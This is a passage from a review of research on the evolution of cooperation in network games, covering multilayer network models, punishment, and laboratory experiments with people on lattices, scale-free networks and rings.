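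Whether extra layers help also depends on how many links they share. Battiston, Perc and Latora (2017), in *Determinants of public cooperation in multiplex networks*, measured the overlap between two layers as the number of links present in both divided by the number present in at least one. Each layer was a random regular graph of 10,000 players with four links each, and the players played the public goods game in groups of five. The table shows the lowest r at which cooperators survived.

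| Number of layers | All links shared | No links shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | about 3.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 3.75 |

When players have the same neighbours in every layer, members of a cluster that cooperates in several layers support one another in each of them. But if a player's neighbours differ between layers, its payoffs from other layers are unrelated to how its neighbours in a given layer behave, so those payoffs cannot protect a cluster there.

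Battiston and colleagues then rewired a growing share of the links in one of two identical layers. The advantage fell suddenly when the overlap dropped below 0.25, which happens once 60 percent of the links have moved. They warn against assuming that several social settings will promote cooperation by themselves. Cooperators took over completely at an r of about 6 regardless of overlap, so shared links mainly help cooperators who would otherwise barely survive or die out.

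Two layers with the same r could settle at different levels of cooperation. The difference was greatest at r = 5 with no shared links. When one layer had r above 6 and the other had r below 3.75, everyone cooperated in the first and defected in the second, regardless of how many links the layers shared.

Liang and colleagues studied complete overlap, in which people play two games with the same four neighbours on a square lattice. When a player decides whether to copy a neighbour in one game, the payoff from the other game has weight θ. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose steadily with θ. At θ = 1, where only the other game's payoff counts, it stayed above 80 percent at every T and S they tested, because a defector's gains in one game no longer help defection spread in that game. Setting θ to 1 is an extreme assumption, since people would have to ignore a behaviour's payoff when deciding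 whether to adopt it.

Liang and colleagues also describe an earlier two-layer model, with the prisoner's dilemma on one layer and the snowdrift game on the other. Letting players copy strategies from the other layer raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and lowered it in the snowdrift game.

### Two layers that fail alone

*Evolution of prosocial behavior in multilayer populations* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2020) extended the weak-selection calculations to several layers. With two layers, people play a donation game in each, where cooperating has a cost of c and gives a benefit of b1 in layer one and b2 in layer two. Each player's payoff is averaged over neighbours within a layer, then added across layers. Players update by the death-birth rule separately in each layer, but a player's total payoff determines how likely others are to copy them.

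As on a single network, cooperation is favoured in layer one if a cooperator there earns more on average than a competitor two steps away. Here, both players' earnings also include their payoffs from layer two, so the result depends on whether people who cooperate in layer one tend to be near people who cooperate in layer two.

In the simplest case, ten players form a ring and have the same two neighbours in both layers. One player starts as a cooperator in layer one, and one of that player's neighbours starts as a cooperator in layer two. On its own, either ring favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds 8/3, or about 2.67, which is also what the exact single-network formula gives. With the two rings coupled, the formulas of Su and colleagues reduce to

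1.5 × b1/c + 0.153 × b2/c > 4.15.

If b2/c is 10, b1/c only needs to exceed 1.74. If both ratios are 2.6, the left side is 4.30, so cooperation is favoured in both rings when they are coupled, even though it fails in each ring alone.

The gain depends on where the first cooperators are. The table gives the threshold when the two layers have the same benefit.

| First cooperators in the two rings | Lowest b/c that favours cooperation in both |
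|---|---|
| Rings not coupled | 2.667 |
| The same person in both | 2.675 |
| Two neighbours | 2.510 |
| Two people two steps apart | 2.553 |

A player who is the only cooperator in both layers bears the cost of cooperation twice and receives no benefit, so coupling the layers does not help. If each layer instead has a different lone cooperator and the two are neighbours, each receives a benefit in the layer where the other cooperates, which offsets part of the cost.

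Coupling can also favour cooperation on networks where no benefit would be large enough without it. A single star never favours cooperation, but Su and colleagues found a way to couple two stars that favours it in both layers. The required b/c is about 34 for ten players and 439 for a hundred, and it grows in proportion to population size, so few real benefits could be large enough on large stars. Coupling two wheel-shaped networks, each of which favours spite on its own, can also favour cooperation in both.

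On larger scale-free networks with an average of four links, coupling lowered the b/c threshold for cooperation in layer one in 99 percent of the cases that Su and colleagues sampled, but it promoted cooperation in both layers in only 10 to 11 percent. In a network of social ties among customers of a Zambian tailor shop, the threshold was 93.3. Coupling this network to the customers' professional ties, where b/c was 30, lowered the threshold to 53.6. Coupling also made cooperation possible under birth-death updating, where selection on a single network always favours defectors.

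These findings look more favourable than those of Battiston and colleagues, who found no gain from layers without common links, but the two groups ask different questions. Su and colleagues ask whether some benefit in layer two, which they choose freely, can raise a single cooperator's small chance of taking over under weak selection. Battiston and colleagues start with half the players cooperating, use the same r in both layers and let payoffs strongly affect copying. Overlap between layers is probably necessary if clusters have to resist defectors for a long time.

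### Playing in one network and copying in another

People do not always learn from those they interact with. Wang, Wang and Perc (2014), in *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation*, used one scale-free layer to determine who played with whom and another to determine who could copy whom. They built both layers by rewiring a network of 10,000 players, who had four links on average, without changing any player's number of links. In some layers hubs were linked mainly to other hubs (assortative mixing), and in others mainly to players with few links (disassortative mixing).

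When neither layer had a preference, the two layers were identical, and cooperators occupied the hubs and formed one or two giant clusters. Nearly every other combination of preferences reduced cooperation.

| Playing layer | Copying layer | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs linked to hubs | The same network | Lower |
| Hubs linked to small players | The same network | Mostly lower, slightly more persistent at high T |
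| Hubs linked to hubs | Hubs linked to small players | Lower |
| Hubs linked to small players | Hubs linked to hubs | Lower |
| Mixing in one layer only | No preference in the other | Lower |

When hubs play mainly with one another but players copy others of any degree, cooperating hubs earn well. However, defectors with few links can pass defection directly to them. In the opposite arrangement, hubs can copy one another but earn too little from playing to hold their position. In both arrangements, the giant cluster broke into many small ones.

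A few links between hubs help a defecting hub return to cooperation, as in the example of the hub with ten links. According to the 2014 result, defection can also pass between hubs that are linked too closely. In the one exception, where both layers were the same network and hubs had few direct links to one another, isolated cooperating hubs kept cooperating under temptations that defeated cooperators elsewhere.

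The lower cooperation between unlike layers has two possible causes, which the design cannot separate. Rewiring one layer changes the mixing, but it also stops players from copying the people they play with. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco had already found that any difference between the two networks makes cooperation harder to evolve. Comparing the results with those from a layer rewired without a mixing preference would show how much the mixing itself contributes.

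### Punishment on two layers

The models of coupled lattices above contain no punishers, and their utility function suggests that fines would have less effect in them. On a straight border in the ordinary game, fining defectors widens the punishers' payoff lead by 1.75 × (β − γ). With p = 0.15 and q = 0.5, and the same border on both lattices, their lead in utility widens by only 0.94 × (β − γ), because part of each player's utility comes from neighbours on the other side of the border. Coupling helps the cluster much more than it helps the punishers' fines. Simulations would have to test whether punishers still displace ordinary cooperators on coupled lattices.

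Other models place enforcement in a second layer. Zhu and colleagues cite work on layers of referees, corruption among those who intervene, and third parties who step in from outside the game.

*Post-Disaster Resource Redistribution and Cooperation Evolution Based on Two-Layer Network Evolutionary Games* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models emergency shelters and the victims in them as two layers. The upper layer is a scale-free network of shelters, which decide what share of their supplies to pool with neighbouring shelters. In the lower layer, the victims in each shelter occupy a lattice, cooperate or defect, and divide the shelter's payoff equally. A shelter receives a subsidy on what it contributes if at least half of its victims cooperate, and pays a fine otherwise. Defecting victims pay a basic fine plus an additional one, which is largest in the shelters that contribute least.

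Chen and colleagues ran each setting 256 times. Victims' cooperation jumped from low to high when the basic fine exceeded about 0.9, while fines on shelters made almost no difference. Larger subsidies and a larger return on pooled supplies both reduced victims' cooperation. Punishing a random share of shelters raised victims' cooperation almost in proportion to that share, up to about 80 percent. Extending fines outwards from the best-connected shelter raised it until the fines reached shelters five or six links away.

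The design limits what these results can show about punishment. No player in the model gives up any payoff to punish others, so there are no second-order free riders and no punishers who could die out. The fines work like a change in the rules of the game. Two defecting victims receive nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator pays the fine. Once the fine exceeds half the cost of cooperating and a victim's share exceeds the whole cost, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other victim does. With these payoffs, one would expect cooperation to jump at some level of fine on any network.

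The shelter network has less influence than it seems to, because shelters form groups with their neighbours but compare themselves with any other shelter, chosen at random, so good behaviour does not have to spread along links. Chen and colleagues also wrongly derive an intermediate best contribution. A shelter's payoff is linear in its contribution, so the best contribution is everything or nothing. With five equal shelters, a return factor of 1.3 and a subsidy of 0.4, each contributed unit returns only 0.66, so a shelter does best by contributing nothing.

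The advice to start with the best-connected shelters rests on a weak comparison. Chen and colleagues compared punishing shelters within a given distance of a hub with punishing a given share of shelters chosen at random. But five or six links from a hub usually reach almost every shelter in a scale-free network, so a fair test would compare equal numbers of punished shelters. Cooperation rose in much the same way, though somewhat more slowly, on a second network based on the real positions of shelters in Beijing. The behaviour on that network was also simulated, so the result does not test the model against what people do after a disaster. The study shows that free and reliable fines from outside can sustain cooperation in a two-layer model, but not that punishment spreads across layers.

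*Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks* (2026) also has an outside planner set the incentives. Its players can cooperate to any degree in a prisoner's dilemma, which they play on one layer while changing strategy on another. The paper calculates the best incentive for each player over time, which depends on the player's position in both layers. A planner who considered only the layer on which people play would therefore give some incentives to the wrong players.

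## Experiments with people on networks

Simulated players copy successful neighbours because modellers program them to. To find out what people do, experimenters put volunteers on virtual networks and pay them according to their earnings in the game. They usually compare cooperation among fixed neighbours with cooperation among neighbours who change every round. If cooperators survive by forming clusters, cooperation should last longer when neighbours stay the same.

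### Students on lattices

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 biology students at three German universities into groups of 16. In 15 groups, each student kept the same four neighbours on a 4 by 4 lattice. In the other ten groups, the students moved to new random positions after every round. They played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds, making one choice per round for all four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors earned 10 cents each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing.

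About 70 percent of the students cooperated in the first round in both treatments, and cooperation then declined similarly. No stable clusters formed. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated defected in the next round 28 percent of the time, although this situation arose only 45 times. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time. These rates are far higher than most models assume. In the simulations by Helbing and colleagues, much rarer random switching was enough for defectors to defeat the punishers.

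A group of 16 leaves little room for clusters, so Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each, as in Nowak and May's model. Cooperators earned 7 cents from each cooperating neighbour, defectors earned 10 cents, and nobody earned anything from a defector. These payoffs give a temptation to defect (T) of about 1.43, at which most players on Segovia-Martin's simulated lattice cooperated.

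The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and 58 rounds with a new set of fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50 percent in the first part and fell for about 25 rounds. It stayed at around 20 percent in the second part, then began at 32 percent in the third and fell again. Both fixed lattices ended close to 20 percent. When Grujić and colleagues simulated their own lattice with unconditional imitation, it ended with either no cooperation or almost full cooperation, depending on the start, rather than the level they observed.

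### A network with hubs

Simulations predict more cooperation on networks with hubs than on lattices, at least when players add up their payoffs. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 1,229 pupils from 42 Spanish secondary schools. Of these, 625 played on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The payoffs were the same as in the Madrid experiment. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 rounds with neighbours who changed every round.

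Cooperation followed nearly the same path on the two fixed networks, starting at around 60 percent, dropping quickly to about 40 and then declining slowly to about 30. When players' neighbours changed, cooperation was low from the start. Players with many links did not cooperate noticeably more or less often than players with few, although the network had too few hubs for a precise comparison.

The experiment is a weaker test of the scale-free models because the pupils saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, so a hub with sixteen links did not look rich. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, hubs gave cooperators no clear advantage when payoffs were averaged this way. The experiment shows that hubs alone do not raise cooperation, but it did not test whether people would follow a neighbour whose total income was visibly much higher than their own.

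### Networks with many or few triangles

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) varied the clustering coefficient while giving everyone five neighbours. In each game, 24 people recruited online played ten rounds. In every round they received ten points and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters increased each contribution and split it equally between the contributor and the five neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate, fully linked groups of six (a coefficient of 1.00) to a random regular graph (0.09).

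In 23 games, contributions fell over the ten rounds in the same way on all five networks. Groups that happened to start higher stayed higher, whatever their network. Suri and Watts argue that such chance differences at the start also explain an earlier result by Alessandra Cassar, who reported significant differences between networks of 18 players. Her networks already differed by about as much in the opening rounds, before their structure could have had much effect.

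Suri and Watts then replaced four players in each game with computer players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, placed so that nearly every person had exactly one as a neighbour. People contributed more beside a full contributor and less beside a non-contributor, but the effect was no larger on networks with many triangles. Triangles made linked neighbours behave more alike, which could lower contributions as easily as raise them.

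In a third set of games, the computer players all contributed fully and sat in adjacent pairs. People two links away from them contributed slightly less than people in the same positions in games without computer players, so cooperation did not spread beyond direct neighbours. People linked to two computer players contributed less than people linked to one, which suggests that some free-rode on them.

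In the low-noise simulations, triangles helped cooperators because a triangle of defectors earned little and its neighbours stopped copying it. People in this experiment saw what their neighbours contributed but not what they earned, so they could not have responded in that way.

### What people did instead of copying the best neighbour

In the Madrid experiment, players' choices did not provide strong evidence that they imitated their best-paid neighbour. More than 70 percent of choices matched that neighbour's last choice, but Grujić and colleagues found about as many matches after they shuffled the players' positions in the data. The best-paid neighbour is nearly always a defector, so anyone who defects appears to be copying. In questionnaires afterwards, none of the students said they had imitated their best-paid neighbour.

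The students' choices depended instead on what they had done in the previous round and on how many of their neighbours had cooperated. Players who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, and the probability was above one half when at least three of the eight had. Players who had defected were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely as the number of cooperating neighbours rose. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 students behaved this way, 41 always or mostly defected, and three always or mostly cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks, and found that the payoffs pupils saw did not predict their next choice.

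This behaviour stops clusters from growing, as a 3 by 3 block of cooperators on the Madrid lattice illustrates. Under unconditional imitation, the block would expand at these payoffs. But a moody defector beside it sees at most three cooperators and probably goes on defecting. Each corner cooperator also sees only three cooperating neighbours. If each had a 60 percent chance of continuing to cooperate, all four would keep cooperating in the next round only 13 percent of the time.

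Conditional cooperation also cancels the influence of hubs. In the models, players with few neighbours copy a cooperating hub because it earns a high payoff. A conditional cooperator with two neighbours gives the hub no more weight than the other neighbour, and the hub itself responds to the average behaviour of its many less-connected neighbours.

Researchers disagree about how far conditional cooperation depends on having fixed neighbours. In the Madrid experiment, conditional cooperators stopped rewarding cooperation when their neighbours changed every round, which suggests that they had been reciprocating with particular people. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the German data and found moody conditional cooperation with both fixed and changing neighbours. They fitted three rules to the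 data: unconditional imitation with random switches, a version of the Fermi rule with random switches, and moody conditional cooperation. In simulations, a lattice did not favour cooperation under any of these rules, even with far more players than in the experiment.

Learning from one's own results may explain the moodiness. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) reports that, of the updating rules tested, only reinforcement learning reproduced all the experimental outcomes. Under this rule, people repeat actions that earned them high payoffs and drop those that did not, without considering what others earn. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) also explains the pattern with reinforcement learning, and its simulated results hardly depended on the network.

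### Stable cooperation on a ring

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had used payoffs and networks for which theory predicts that cooperation fails. They designed two experiments around the weak-selection rule b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours.

In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds on small rings, each with two neighbours, at a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Their positions were fixed in seven sessions and changed every round in the other six. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when they changed, and in the second half of the game it was significantly higher on the fixed rings.

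The second experiment had 1,163 online participants in 48 sessions of about 24 people, who played for 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Rand and colleagues combined benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours (k). For the three of the nine combinations that satisfy b/c > k, they also ran sessions in which positions changed every round.

| | b/c above k, fixed | b/c equal to or below k, fixed | b/c above k, changing positions |
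|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the second half | Stable | Falling | Falling |
| Cooperators clustered together | Yes | No | No |
| Surrounded cooperators who then defected | 5.1% | 14.1% | not given |

Cooperation ended no higher when b/c equaled k than when b/c was below k. Whether b/c exceeded k also predicted cooperation after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c itself, so the results do not merely show that people cooperate more when the benefit-to-cost ratio is higher.

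The favourable combinations were only slightly above the theoretical threshold. On a ring of 24 people, the exact threshold is 2.2 with two neighbours and 5.5 with four, so a ratio of 6 with four neighbours only just exceeds it. Rand and colleagues calculate that random switching at 5.1 percent also raises the threshold, from 2 to 3.35 for two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 for four.

### Comparing the designs

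Most of the earlier experiments did use unfavourable payoffs by this standard. For a prisoner's dilemma that is not a donation game, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S).

With the Madrid payoffs this is 17/3, or 5.67, which is less than the eight neighbours each student had.

| Experiment | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
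| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | Fell |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | Fell |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | Fell to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Fell to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, hubs | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, ratio above k | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Stable |

The largest experiment is the exception, since cooperation fell on both of its networks even though the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. Rand and colleagues object that it had only one run per network and that teenagers may experiment more than adults. The first objection is not very strong, because cooperation followed the same path on two separate networks of over 600 people. The second is plausible, because frequent random switching breaks up clusters. If cooperators surrounded by cooperators defect 28 percent of the time,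 as in the German experiment, a player whose neighbours always cooperate has a 4 percent chance of cooperating for ten rounds in a row. If they defect 5.1 percent of the time, the chance is 59 percent.

Rand and colleagues suggest that people switch less when conditions favour cooperation. Traulsen's students may therefore have defected so often because they correctly judged that their game was bad for cooperators. If so, the high switching rates are partly a result of the payoffs and are not an independent explanation of the failure.

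They also propose a reason why the condition might work for people who do not copy successful neighbours. When b/c is above k, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to gain. With four neighbours, cooperating cost 40 points, and each cooperating neighbour returned 60 at the highest ratio. At the lowest ratio each returned 20, so a cooperator needed two to break even. People who cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would then behave as the condition predicts without comparing payoffs with anyone.

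This idea does not fit the two Spanish experiments. In both, a cooperator among defectors earned nothing, the same as everyone earned if all defected. Cooperating could never lead to a loss, but cooperation still fell. Participants may have cared more that the defectors beside them earned more than they did.

Reciprocity between particular people is another possible explanation. Changing everyone's neighbours each round prevents clusters from forming, but it also prevents people from rewarding or retaliating against the same partners, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of clustering from that of reciprocity. Rand and colleagues answer that cooperation also fell in earlier experiments with fixed partners. However, reciprocity is easier with few partners and more rewarding when benefits are high, the same conditions that satisfy b/c > k.

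### Adding punishment to a fixed network

Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, tested whether punishment and a fixed network reinforce each other, as simulations suggest. They had 225 students at two Chinese universities play 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, without telling them the number of rounds. In one treatment, each student played two random opponents per round. In the second, students were arranged in a ring and played the same two neighbours every round. The third also used a ring, but students could choose to punish instead of cooperating or defecting.

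The table shows what a player earned from one neighbour.

| Player's choice | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects | Neighbour punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −2 | −5 |
| Defect | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Punish | 2 | −2 | −5 |

The fixed ring helped cooperation greatly, and punishment added nothing. The next table gives medians across players.

| | Random opponents | Fixed ring | Fixed ring with punishment |
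|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 4% | 38% | 37% |
| Defection | 96% | 62% | 52% |
| Punishment | not available | not available | 7% |
| Payoff per round | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
| Cooperation after round 10 | Very low | Rising slowly | Falling |

Students used punishment mostly in place of defection, and it removed the entire payoff gain from the fixed ring. Cooperators were also less likely to have cooperating neighbours than on the ring without punishment. With four fixed neighbours, median cooperation was about 9 percent with or without punishment. In that setting, players who cooperated more earned less once punishment was available, so they had no reason to conclude that cooperating pays.

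Li and colleagues give three reasons why punishment failed. It may signal a wish to hurt, and in earlier experiments people retaliated for several rounds without cooperating more. Heavy losses may also discourage players and make them careless. Third, punishment weakens the link between cooperating and earning well. They caution that they tested only one set of payoffs and that a larger fine might work better. Each treatment also ran in only two sessions, and neighbours influence each other, so there are far fewer independent observations than students.

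The experiment's design differs from the simulations in ways that probably matter as much as human psychology. In the models, cooperators who punish contribute and punish in the same round, but here a student had to give up cooperating to punish. Li and colleagues describe the punishment as costing 1 and taking away 4. Compared with defecting, however, punishing lowers the student's own payoff by 2 and the neighbour's by only 3. Compared with cooperating, it leaves the student's payoff unchanged and lowers the neighbour's by 7.

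The fine also applies to a neighbour regardless of what they do that round. A defector who returns to cooperation in the same round as the punishment gets −5, while one who keeps defecting gets −3. In the models by Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund and by Helbing and colleagues, a player avoids the punishers' fines as soon as they contribute.

Fifty rounds would in any case be too few to reproduce the simulated result, in which punishers displace cooperators who leave the punishing to others. In the run that Helbing and colleagues followed, these cooperators took up to 2,000 steps to disappear because the two types first had to sort into separate areas, and a ring of students is too small for this sorting. The experiment shows that giving people on a small network the option to punish can waste the gains from the network. It does not test whether punishers displace cooperators who don't punish.

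Li and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the rule that Rand and colleagues tested. In the payoffs without punishment, b/c is 2, which equals the number of neighbours on the ring, so cooperation should have decayed, as it did in the online experiment. Instead, it rose slowly. Reciprocity between two fixed partners over 50 rounds may explain the rise.

### Other experiments with punishment

More links can make punishment more wasteful. In *Monitoring and punishment networks in a common-pool resource dilemma*, Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori (2018) had people draw on a shared resource and varied who could observe and punish whom. On every network, people punished those who took the most. When everybody could observe and punish everybody else, they punished more, and groups gained the least from the resource. Antisocial punishment was also more common on networks with many links and on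 those where punishment could go both ways. Models in which only defectors receive fines leave out this drawback of having many links.

In *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, Bond (2019) reconstructed the contacts between participants in laboratory games and traced how one person's cooperation affected the next person's. Cooperation spread under every punishment scheme, but it reached further and lasted longer when punishing cost little and the fine was large. This agrees with Li and colleagues' suggestion that a larger fine might have changed their result.

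*If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) compared mild and severe fines in experiments based on the snowdrift game. Severe fines were not always more effective, even when they cost the punisher the same. They did better only under conditions so bad that people would hardly ever have cooperated without sanctions.

In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) worked outside the laboratory with 496 people in four rural Colombian communities, who made decisions about others they knew. Within pairs, people tended to exploit and punish those who exploited and punished them. The basic lattice models leave out this kind of retaliation because their players don't remember who fined them.

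Dewey, Ando and colleagues (2024) found in *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* that people took longer to punish than to cooperate or defect, so punishing may require more thought.

Cutting links to defectors can partly replace fining them. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often, because they dropped defectors and sought out cooperators. Cooperation failed when links changed only rarely. On most of the fixed networks described here, each person made one choice that applied to all neighbours, so someone who stopped cooperating to get back at a defector also hurt every cooperating neighbour.
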